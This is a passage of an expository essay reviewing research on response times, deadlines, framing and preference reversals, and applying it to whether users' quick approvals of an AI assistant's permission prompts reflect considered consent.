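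Reminding people that they can refuse can make them more likely to agree. The consultancy Irrational Labs describes two field experiments from 2019 in which Farley and colleagues asked people to fill in a questionnaire or lend their phone. In each experiment, 45% agreed to the plain request. Adding "Feel free to say no" raised agreement to 76% for the questionnaire and 95% for the phone. These were ordinary favours, and the polite phrase may have made the person asking more likeable. Even so, designers who add "you can decline" to a permission prompt shouldn't assume that the people who say yes are more willing.

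### What a second request should show

If someone asks again, the response should depend on what led to the first unconsidered or unwilling yes. In the experiments described here, nobody was asked the same thing twice, so this remains largely untested.

A mindless yes should recur as long as the request keeps its familiar form, because the person is following the same script. It should become less likely when the form is unfamiliar or the request is obviously a burden. Someone who let a stranger copy five pages without listening to the reason might listen if the stranger asked to copy twenty.

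A startled yes should fade with the state that produced it, perhaps quickly. In a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Spiewak, people were frightened and then relieved in a laboratory, but heard the request only after leaving the building, about two minutes later. By then the scare no longer made them more likely to agree. However, they were hearing the request for the first time. A person who has already agreed may agree again to be consistent, since people who have begun something, or even prepared to begin it, tend to carry on. A shopper who accepted a questionnaire while flustered might therefore finish it when calm, although they would have refused if asked five minutes later.

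A yes given under social pressure should last as long as the pressure does. If the student experimenter came back after an hour and asked for the phone again, most people would presumably hand it over, and the repetition could add to the pressure. A different setting should change the answer. Sommers and Bohns cite earlier experiments in which people complied less with requests made by email or flyer than with requests made in person. They expect more refusals if people can tick "no" on a form in private, but little change if the person asking stands over them while they fill it in.

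On this account, people should feel less pressure from a permission box on a screen than from a colleague at the desk, since nobody is there to take offence. An employee whose manager is watching the screen could still feel pressured. To find out whether that employee agreed willingly, someone would have to ask again after the manager had left, and make it clear that the employee would not be penalised for saying no.

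## Does a fast answer mean an unconsidered one?

Timing an answer is the easiest way to judge whether someone considered it, since it takes only one answer and two clock readings. Researchers have often argued, plausibly, that habit works quickly and weighing options takes time, so a quick answer probably came from habit. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 2007 that response times could help separate instinctive choices from reasoned ones. According to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a survey of the field, many studies of generosity have used them this way.

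Easy questions get fast answers too. Most people would immediately refuse to let an assistant delete the only copy of their wedding photographs, and nobody would call the refusal thoughtless. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, point out that "automatic processes are fast" does not imply "fast choices are automatic". To infer that a fast choice was automatic, a researcher would have to rule out everything else that makes people quick.

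### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is the most widely used account of how people make quick choices between two options. It predicts both what a person chooses and how long they take. Much of the early evidence for it comes from studies of how people or animals judge what they see. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, describe a task in which a viewer watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and reports the direction of the drift. Answers are fast and almost always right when many dots move together, but slow and often wrong when few do.

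The same model can describe a preference. Suppose a person choosing between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea prefers the mountains on the whole. In the model, they keep a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero and rises or falls a little each moment. The changes favour the mountains on average, but they vary at random, as the person thinks of the view and then of the long drive. The person chooses the mountains if the total reaches an upper threshold first, and the sea if it reaches a lower one first.

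Two numbers determine what happens. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the preferred option, so it measures the strength of the preference. The threshold, *b*, is the distance from zero to either boundary. It measures caution, because a person with a high threshold needs more evidence before answering. If the random part has a standard size, the formulas are:

Chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bv*))

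Mean decision time = (*b*/*v*) tanh(*bv*)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in its brackets grows. For a person with no preference, *v* is zero, both choices are equally likely and the mean time is *b*². This is the longest mean time possible in the model for a given level of caution, so the slowest answers may be the weakest evidence of what someone wants.

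These are the results for three imaginary people:

| Person | *v* | *b* | Chooses the preferred option | Mean time (in the model's units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, almost indifferent | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Careful, with a clear preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careless, with a moderate preference | 1 | 0.3 | 65% | 0.09 |

The second person takes half as long as the first and is much more likely to choose what they prefer. The third is faster still but only a little more likely than the first to choose what they prefer. Speed can therefore come from a clear preference or from a low threshold. A careful person with a threshold of 1 would need a drift of about 11 to answer as fast on average as the careless person, and would then almost never choose the wrong option.

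One fast answer isn't enough to tell which of these people gave it. It is also no more likely to be a mistake than a slow answer from the same person to the same question. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) note in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that in the basic model, with drift and threshold fixed, the time a decision takes is independent of which option the person chooses. The careless person chooses the preferred option 65% of the time, whether the answer is quick or slow by their standards.

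Speed and accuracy are correlated across different questions or people, but the direction depends on what varies. When one careful person answers many questions, the fast answers tend to be accurate because those questions were easy. But if many people answer the same question and differ only in caution, the faster ones tend to be less accurate. An analyst who pools everyone's clicks on every prompt could find either pattern, or none.

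### Telling a clear preference from low caution

With many answers, an analyst can separate the strength of a preference, *v*, from the level of caution, *b*. Choices alone determine only the product *bv*, so a strong preference with little caution looks the same as a weak one with a lot. Response times make it possible to calculate *v*/*b* as well. If a choice of the preferred option counts as +1 and the other as −1, this ratio equals the average choice divided by the average time. The analyst can then work out *v* and *b* from their product and ratio.

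The careless person in the table chooses the preferred option 65% of the time, which implies that *bv* is about 0.3. The average choice is 0.65 − 0.35, or roughly 0.3, and dividing it by the average time of 0.09 gives a *v*/*b* of about 3.3. Multiplying *bv* by *v*/*b* gives *v*² ≈ 1, and dividing *bv* by *v*/*b* gives *b*² ≈ 0.09. So the drift is 1 and the threshold is 0.3, as in the table.

Echenique and colleagues tried this kind of estimation on data from an experiment in which people chose between amounts of money paid at different dates. They fitted the model to 100 choices per person and used it to predict another 40. Its predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and were more accurate with response times than without. Similar formulas appear in recent work on learning from human choices, such as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024).

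The method requires knowing which option a person prefers. In one common design, people first rate a set of snacks and then choose between pairs of them, so choosing the lower-rated snack counts as an error. The method also assumes that the person's caution stays the same throughout. Someone who reads the first ten permission prompts of the day and clicks through the next fifty has no single threshold, so an average over all sixty would not describe either period.

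A habit of saying yes causes a further difficulty because it differs from both a preference and a general lack of caution. A model can represent this habit by placing the threshold for yes closer to the starting point than the threshold for no. Palmer and colleagues' model allows this, although the formulas above assume equal distances. Suppose a person would rather refuse a request, with a drift of 1 towards no. If both thresholds are 1 away, they will wrongly approve it 12% of the time. If the threshold for yes is only 0.1 away and the threshold for no stays at 1, they will approve it about 80% of the time, and usually quickly.

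On harmless requests, the same habit produces fast, correct approvals, just as a clear preference would. The two explanations predict different responses only to requests the person should refuse, so planting such requests is useful here as well.

### Why selfish choices looked faster

Krajbich and colleagues showed how badly researchers can go wrong when they treat fast choices as unconsidered. In their first experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, one always better for the chooser and the other for the stranger. Selfish choices typically took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100. A researcher could easily conclude from these times that selfishness is instinctive and generosity requires thought.

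But many of the choices asked people to give up a lot for a small benefit to the stranger, and people took the selfish option 64% of the time. For most people, the selfish option was often the easy choice. Krajbich and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much they valued money for someone else, and from that how strongly they preferred one option to the other. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices took about the same time. The more often a person chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones. People who chose each option about half the time showed almost no difference in speed.

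Krajbich and colleagues then produced a misleading result on purpose. They took data from 41 people who had each chosen 216 times between $25 now and a larger sum later. People had chosen the two about equally often, with no significant difference in speed. When the researchers kept only 140 choices per person, selected to make the immediate money attractive, taking the $25 became significantly faster than waiting (1,152 milliseconds against 1,257). Anyone who saw only those choices might have concluded that impatience is instinctive. Here too, the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for strength of preference.

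Their last experiment revisited an influential 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. Groups of four people each received 40 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member. Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster gave more, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play the game three times, with three different returns:

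| Return to each member per unit given | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

People who decided faster gave more when the return was high and less when it was low. At the original return, the difference wasn't significant and was in the opposite direction to the 2012 result. If fast choices were instinctive, the same people would have to be instinctively generous in one version of the game and selfish in another. A simpler explanation is that people decide quickly when they find one option clearly more attractive.

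This last result is the most persuasive because the researchers directly changed how attractive giving was and saw the pattern reverse. In the first two experiments, they had to estimate strength of preference from the choices themselves, and the first had only 25 people, so it could have missed a small real difference in speed. Together, the results show only that comparing response times is a poor way to find an instinct to cooperate. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out such an instinct.

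### Slow answers and inner conflict

Rand himself came round to a similar view. *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) reports seven studies of people deciding whether to help others at a cost to themselves. Completely selfish and completely cooperative decisions were both quick, while decisions in between took longest. Making people feel more torn slowed their decisions and led them to make more of these intermediate ones.

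A later review, *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018), shows the same hump in data from 1,454 people. It also explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. Most of an experiment's fast decisions will be selfish or cooperative depending on whether it attracts many thoroughly selfish people or many committed cooperators. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports a similar effect from partners' behavior. In repeated games, people were quicker to cooperate than to defect when most of their partners had just cooperated, and quicker to defect when most had not.

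Some theorists hold that, in moral dilemmas, agreeing to harm one person to save several takes more deliberation than refusing, so people should take longer to agree. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* found that people did take longer to agree when a dilemma caused them little conflict, but took longer to refuse when it caused moderate conflict.

One might reply that feeling torn is just what careful thought feels like. Evans and colleagues tested this in their last two studies by encouraging some people to rely on intuition and others on reflection. Those relying on intuition cooperated more, but they felt no more or less conflicted, and their decisions were no more or less extreme. So a person can apparently be torn without reflecting much, and reflect without being torn. (These were instructions about how to decide. What happens when someone imposes a deadline or a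 delay is a different question from what a stopwatch shows about people deciding at their own pace.)

A slow answer is not proof of a considered one. In a laboratory, it is fair to assume some deliberation once an answer takes long enough, and Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, set that threshold at around half a minute. But at home, a person may leave a permission prompt open while they make coffee, then click yes without reading it, and the software would record a response time of six minutes.

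### When habit and deliberation compete

The timing of mistakes is the best evidence against the idea that all choices come from a single process and that speed reflects only how easy they are. In the basic drift-diffusion model, a person's wrong answers to a question take as long on average as their right ones, but in real experiments the wrong answers are sometimes faster and sometimes slower.

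In *Errors, Fast and Slow*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) explain this with two processes, only one of which produces any given answer. The intuitive process is faster and more consistent, and the deliberative one is right more often than wrong. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. The intuitive process leads to the colour the word names, and the deliberative one usually leads to the ink colour. These answers match when "red" is printed in red ink and conflict when "blue" is printed in red ink. When they conflict, most mistakes come from the intuitive process, so mistakes should be fast. When they match, the intuitive process is usually right, so more of the mistakes come from the deliberative one and should be slow.

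The idea applies directly to permission prompts. Imagine a user who answers half of all requests from habit, in one second, and says yes to 95% of those. The user reads the other half, taking five seconds, and judges 80% of them correctly. The averages would be:

| Request | Approved | Mean time to approve | Refused | Mean time to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 87.5% | 2.8 seconds | 12.5% | 4.2 seconds |
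| Harmful | 57.5% | 1.7 seconds | 42.5% | 4.8 seconds |

This user approves harmful requests faster than harmless ones because reading leads them to refuse most of the harmful ones, so the approvals that remain come mainly from habit. If a group of users approved planted requests much faster than they refused them, that would suggest they were approving some out of habit, but it wouldn't show which of the harmless requests they had read.

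Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested their two-process account on 31 tasks from other researchers' experiments, none designed to test it. They made four predictions for each task, and 104 of the 124 tests were significant at the 1% level. The least reliable prediction was fast mistakes under conflict, which reached that level in 21 of the 31 tasks. More elaborate versions of the drift-diffusion model can also reproduce fast or slow mistakes, for example by letting the starting point vary between trials. But they do so by fitting the data afterwards, whereas the two-process account predicts which trials will have fast mistakes and which will have slow ones.

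Conflict trials might still simply be harder, as Krajbich and colleagues objected. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) address this objection in *Noise and Bias*, using choices between lotteries. They used some of the choices to estimate how much each person valued different lotteries, and looked for mistakes in the rest. If only strength of preference mattered, mistakes should become gradually more common as two lotteries approach equal value, with no sudden change at the point where one overtakes the other. A person who also follows the rule "take the sure thing" will make few mistakes when the sure option is slightly better and many when it is slightly worse. The researchers found this jump in mistakes when one option was certain, and they found the predicted differences in response time after allowing for strength of preference.

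So several processes are probably at work in many decisions, but Krajbich and colleagues are still right about the inference. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors agree with them that sorting answers into fast and slow is a fallacy. The method Alós-Ferrer's group uses compares average times across many trials, and it requires knowing beforehand what habit would favour and what the right answer is, which nobody knows when someone gives an ordinary yes to an ordinary request.

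### Answers too quick for reading

The timing of a single answer can show only that the person didn't have time to read the question. Palmer and colleagues model response time as decision time plus a separate amount for seeing the stimulus and making the movement, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) likewise allows for the time a person needs to take in a query. Reading a written request takes a minimum amount of time, which neither a strong preference nor a low decision threshold can reduce.

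The minimum varies from person to person, so it is best to measure it. In their 2016 experiment, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer timed how long each participant took to read the instructions and answer a few questions about themselves, and used the total as a measure of that person's general speed. An AI company could do something similar with a short introductory text. A user who reads 60 words of it in 15 seconds is reading 240 words a minute, which is about normal for an adult reading English silently.

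Now the assistant asks, "May I delete the 212 files in the folder 'Old installers'? This frees 8 GB, but you will not be able to undo it." The request has 24 words, so this user needs about six seconds to read it. If they click yes after a second and a half, they have had time to read only the first six words, "May I delete the 212 files". They cannot have read the folder's name or the warning in the normal way. By the same arithmetic, the people who joined the fictitious network NameDrop spent long enough on its terms to read about 6% of them.

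People can skim, so a cautious analyst would set the limit lower, perhaps at half the normal reading time. The limit would then be three seconds, and a click after one and a half would still be too fast. A click after four seconds would pass, but it wouldn't show that the user had read the prompt, since they might have been looking at something else. The analyst also has to start timing when the information becomes available. If the assistant had already described the deletion in the message above the prompt, the user may have read about it and decided before the prompt appeared.

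Any limit on response time has to account for the length of the question. In the 2016 experiment, the researchers compared response times only between questions with the same number of sentences and nearly the same number of words. Equally careful users will take longer to answer an assistant's forty-word request for permission than an eight-word one.

An answer that beats the limit may still be considered, because practised users can recognise a request without reading it. A developer whose coding agent asks to run the same tests forty times a day may recognise the command at a glance, and may have decided weeks ago that it is safe. Their half-second yes then applies a decision they have already thought through. But they may instead recognise only the box, as the students in Vance and colleagues' phone experiment increasingly seemed to. Both kinds of user would approve the usual command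 equally fast. A tester could tell them apart by changing the command so that it also deleted the project folder, while leaving the rest of the screen unchanged. A developer who recognises the command should stop at the altered one, while someone who recognises only the box will probably approve it as quickly as usual.

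## Do people change their answer when made to wait or think?

People who choose to answer quickly may differ from slower people in what they want, how careful they are or how hard they find the question. Experimenters can address this by randomly assigning people to hurry or wait. With enough people, both groups will contain similar shares of the generous, the careless and the confused, so a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the imposed timing. Imposing a deadline or delay therefore gives stronger evidence that time affects answers than recording how long people take when left to themselves.

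Randomly assigning people a deadline shows only how hurrying affects a group's answers on average. Researchers have to let the same person answer twice to learn whether that person would have answered differently with more time.

### Hurrying people into generosity

The best-known deadline experiments are two of the ten studies in Rand, Greene and Nowak's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). Four players decided how much money to put into a common pot, a game that Krajbich and colleagues later repeated. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to think for at least ten. In the experiment with students, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their money. Rand and his co-authors took this as further evidence that cooperation is intuitive, and concluded that reflection makes people more selfish.

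However, the researchers had left out people who missed the deadline, about half of those told to hurry. With everyone included, the gap among the students shrank to 8.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated the student experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand advised on the design, which added an on-screen timer. Even so, 66% of those under the deadline took too long, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. Across all participants, the hurried players gave 0.37 points less than those told to wait. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried players gave 10.37 points more.

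Leaving people out can create such a gap even if the deadline has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 40%. The hurried and unhurried groups would then both give 50% on average. If the researchers drop the slow deciders from the hurried group for missing the deadline, that group's average rises to 60%, while the unhurried group's stays at 50%. The gap comes from the difference between naturally fast and naturally slow people, as it would without an experiment.

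Counting everyone also has a drawback. If nobody obeyed the deadline, the two groups would behave alike even if real hurry changed people's choices. Here, the instructions did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried players took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the others between 22 and 34. The replication is therefore good evidence that roughly halving people's time did not change how much they gave, but weaker evidence about answers given in two or three seconds.

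A better test sets a deadline that people can meet. According to Capraro's *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a review of the field, Everett and colleagues let people practise first and gave them 15 seconds instead of ten. Only 2% missed the deadline, and the hurried people cooperated more. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used money instead of a deadline, charging hurried players 30 cents for every second they took and paying the others €1 if they waited ten seconds. Hurry had no overall effect, but it made people who tended to care about others more generous and competitive people less generous.

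Pooling the experiments hasn't settled the dispute. Rand combined 67 of them in 2016 and found that relying on intuition increased cooperation. Critics then combined 82 and traced the whole effect to experiments that told people to follow their emotions, an instruction that may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Rand replied in 2019 that the critics had left out relevant games, and that the effect survived once these were included. The effect was small, at about 3%.

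A 2023 revision of Capraro's review covered a wider range of social decisions, including honesty and moral dilemmas. Intuition seemed to favour self-protection more than kindness. When relying on intuition, people avoided being harmed, avoided harming others (especially when doing so was risky for themselves) and disliked getting less than others. So hurrying people doesn't seem to make them more agreeable in general, though these experiments mostly involved small sums of money, not requests for permission.

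### Answering twice

Some experiments on fast and slow thinking use the two-response method, which Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced in 2011. People answer first under pressure, usually from a deadline and a memory task, and then again at leisure.

*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports seven studies of sharing money that used the method. In the first, students chose between two ways of dividing 100 points with a stranger, such as 61 to 39 or 51 to 49. Before each choice, they had to memorize a pattern of four crosses in a grid. They then had four seconds to choose, roughly the time it took to read the options. After picking out the pattern from four alternatives, they saw the choice again with no time limit.

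People usually kept their first answer. In the first three studies, which used three different games, they changed 14% to 17% of their choices. In the game with 100 points, 7.6% of choices went from fair to selfish and 8.8% from selfish to fair. A fourth study repeated this game but made people wait ten seconds before their second answer, and they changed their choices no more often.

The pattern is similar in reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many think of 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. In experiments with such problems, people keep most of their first answers, including many of the wrong ones, however long they have to think.

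Whether someone reconsiders depends partly on how right the first answer feels. Thompson and her co-authors asked people to rate this feeling after their first answer. The stronger the feeling, the less time people spent rethinking and the less often they changed their minds. But the feeling depended on how easily the answer had come, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The wrong answer "ten cents", for example, comes very easily. Bago and colleagues found a similar pattern in decisions about money, where the choices people later changed were the ones they had found harder to make at first.

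An AI assistant could ask users how sure they are and give the unsure ones more time. That would help with close decisions, but it would probably miss reflexive answers, because a yes given out of habit comes easily and may feel right.

### Sixty seconds to change one's mind

*Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) recorded people's choices throughout a minute, rather than at only two moments. In each game, a person could keep $1 or give it up so that someone else received a sum ranging from nothing to $10. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and carried out the choice the person had selected at that moment. If they had not yet chosen, neither player got anything. People therefore had a financial reason to answer at once and to switch as soon as they changed their minds.

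In any one game, between 15% and 23% of people changed their choice. Over ten games, about two thirds changed at least one. Some people were more likely to change than others. In the games where only one player had a decision to make, people changed about 20% of their choices on average. If everyone had been equally likely to change, only about 11% would have kept their original choice in all ten games, but 31% did.

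With more time, people became less willing to give up $1 when the other person would receive 50 cents or nothing, and more willing when the other person would receive several dollars. This may help explain why deadline experiments disagree, because an experiment that offers only one rate of exchange can show a change in only one direction.

People took in the stakes within about five seconds. About 15% gave at once when the gift was worthless to the other person, compared with over 60% when it was worth $10. They responded to the stakes more strongly after thinking for longer. A study of permission requests could look for the same effect by checking whether users who have to wait distinguish more sharply between deleting a temporary file and deleting a year's work.

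### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If someone gives the same answer after a pause, they may have known what they wanted from the start and confirmed it by thinking further. But they may also be sticking to the answer because they have already given it. Changing it would take effort and might look inconsistent, and a person can easily spend the extra time finding reasons for what they said before.

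Researchers can check for such commitment by having a separate group answer only once, without a deadline, as Bago and colleagues did for their first three studies. In the 100-point game, 43% of this group's choices were selfish, compared with 50% of the second answers in the main study. The gaps in the other two games were smaller. Bago and colleagues conclude that a wish to be consistent can't explain why so few answers changed.

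This check could miss an effect of commitment because it compares averages. Suppose that 50 of 100 people first choose selfishly and 50 generously, and that ten in each group would switch if they reflected freely. The group would split evenly whether or not commitment stopped those 20 from switching. Bago and colleagues observed fairly similar numbers of changes in each direction, so their averages could have hidden a good deal of commitment. The people who answered only once also didn't think for long in the game with 100 points, taking about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for those under the deadline.

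The minute-long experiment is better evidence that most first choices were sound, because changes were uncommon even though people risked losing out by sticking to a choice they no longer preferred. But payment can only encourage people to act on second thoughts, so it wouldn't change the answers of people who never reconsidered.

Commitment is a particular problem for "Are you sure?" prompts, because a person who has just clicked yes out of habit can click yes again out of the same habit. The software then records two approvals that the person barely considered. Making a random half of users wait before their first answer would be more informative. If those users refused more often, some of the immediate approvals in the other half were probably unconsidered.

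### Hurry and wording

A framing effect is a change of answer caused by describing the same options differently. Suppose someone receives $100 and must choose between gambling with it and accepting a certain outcome, described as either "keep $40" or "lose $60". People tend to gamble more when they read the "lose" version, although the certain outcome leaves them with $40 in both versions.

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (2017), found that the framing of a risky choice affected people's decisions more under time pressure, with both imaginary and real money. They took this as a sign that framing effects come from fast, emotional thinking, which people correct when they have time.

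Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson offered another explanation in *Time to Pay Attention?* (2022). They repeated the experiment with 40 students while tracking their eyes. Time pressure again made the framing effect larger, but it also made the students take in less of the information and concentrate on the parts that signalled a reward. The students might therefore have been weighing the options in the usual way, but without some of the facts.

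The two explanations suggest different ways to write a permission prompt. If hurried users react emotionally to words such as "lose", the assistant should choose neutral words. If they read only part of the request, it should put the most important fact where they will look first. Extra time should help in either case, but it would not eliminate the framing effect, because people who weren't hurried also showed it.

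### When slowing down does not help

Many experiments compare hurried people with people told to take their time. If the second group does better, slowing down may have helped, or hurrying may have hurt the first group while slowing down did nothing. To find out which, researchers need a third group that works at its own pace.

In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) gave 1,706 people problems in which intuition often misleads. In one, people read that Linda is a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Compared with people working at their own pace, those who had to hurry did clearly worse. Those who had to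 slow down did slightly better at most, and the evidence for even that was mixed.

Extra time also helps only if people know enough to use it. Lawson and colleagues separately tested whether people knew the simple rule behind each problem, and this knowledge helped to predict who would get it right. Someone who doesn't know the rule can spend a long time thinking about how well Linda fits the stereotype. Similarly, a user who has never heard of a derived-data cache gains little from ten more seconds to consider a request to delete one.

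A more recent experiment looks more favourable to slow thinking. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. Those told to take their time chose better than those told to decide quickly and intuitively. They didn't seem to switch to a different method, such as adding up the forecasts step by step. In both groups, the same model of rapidly combining all the evidence fitted most people best. No group worked at its own pace, so the gap could again be due to hurrying making choices worse. But people had everything they needed in front of them, which is when extra time is most likely to help.

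### Giving time and causing thought

A delay gives people time to think, but they can use it for something else. If a button stays grey for ten seconds, a person may read the request or just watch the countdown.

Cooling-off periods for purchases are the most familiar legal use of delay. In the United States, buyers can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days, and in the European Union they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. American sellers surveyed by the legal scholar Jeff Sovern for a 2014 article reported that few customers used these rights.

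When few buyers cancel, it may be because most are happy with what they bought, or because they forgot the deadline, disliked the paperwork or felt committed once they had paid. The sale stands unless they act, and nobody asks them to confirm it, whereas some laws on medical decisions require confirmation. A cooling-off period lets buyers who regret a purchase cancel it, but a buyer's failure to cancel is weak evidence that they thought again.

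Waiting may affect people's answers more when they are emotional. Kessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Grimm and Mengel in which one player proposed how to split some money and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People rejected fewer offers if they had a few minutes to cool down first. Kessler and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which a whole day to deliberate had no effect on generosity. One possible reason for the difference is that a poor offer makes people angry and the anger fades, while a decision about giving is calm from the start. If so, a short wait should affect a startled yes more than a habitual one.

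Asking people to explain a request in their own words demands more of them. Some doctors do this before surgery, asking the patient to describe the operation and its risks and correcting any mistakes. Fink and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at seven American veterans' hospitals, published in 2010 as *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*. The practice improved patients' understanding by only a few percentage points.

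An explanation is better evidence of considered consent than a pause because a person who has taken nothing in can't give one. But it shows only that they understood the decision, not that they weighed it. A patient may describe the risks perfectly and agree because the surgeon seems to expect it. The task also has to require some understanding. Some software makes users type a project's name before deleting it, but they can copy the letters without thinking about the deletion. Asking what they would lose if the project disappeared would be a better test, though few people would tolerate answering that every time they deleted a temporary file.

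Another approach is to ask for the person's own judgment before showing them the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping one ingredient, with an AI suggesting swaps that were sometimes wrong. In one design people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

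Later work suggests that judging first has a drawback, apparently because recording a judgment makes people inclined to defend it. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Some saw its findings immediately, and others had to record their own first. Those who recorded their own first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

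Before an assistant deletes files, it could ask the user, "Which of these do you still need?" and only then show which ones it plans to remove. The user can't answer that question by clicking yes, and any conflict between the answer and the assistant's list would show up before anything was deleted. But a user who barely remembers the files would have to make up an answer, and might then stand by it.

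## What does it show when the answer changes with the wording?

If a person's answer changes when a tester rewords the same options, the wording probably influenced the answer, and the person may not have had a settled preference between those options. They may still have weighed both versions carefully.

### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

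| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | One chance in three that all 600 live, two in three that none do | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, also found a clear effect in answers to the same problem from 88,181 people in 47 countries. In the survey's full data, described in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, most of them women,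 but Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), also found the effect across 36 samples, at about half its original size.

The framing effect doesn't appear every time. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a decision about lifting COVID restrictions and found a gap of only about five percentage points. The study's "saved" wording repeated the total of 600, which made the arithmetic easier to see. Most of the 11 other pandemic replications Gaines reviews found a substantial effect.

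Each person in the pandemic survey saw only one version, so we can't tell from the percentages how many would have switched. If the two groups were alike, at least 30% of people would have answered differently under the other wording. The figure could in principle be as high as 97%, if many people would have switched in the unexpected direction and offset those who switched in the expected one.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, gave people both wordings, one after the other. Among participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, about 20% showed the framing effect in their own answers. Some of the rest may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it, so 20% could be too low.

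### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers one option when choosing but ranks the other higher when pricing or rating, as some people did with cleaner air and a better computer. Slovic's view that people construct their preferences owes a lot to earlier experiments with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs such as this one:

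| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win | $4, with a 99% chance | $1, with a 1% chance | gain of $3.95 |
| Large prize | $16, with a 33% chance | $2, with a 67% chance | gain of $3.94 |

The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair, and about half the time they picked the one more likely to win. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the bet with the large prize in every pair where they had picked the bet more likely to win.

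Carelessness can't explain these reversals, because it would have produced about as many in the other direction, and 83% of the students never made one of those. Students also rated their preference for the likely win just as strong when they later reversed it as when they didn't, so the reversals weren't close calls.

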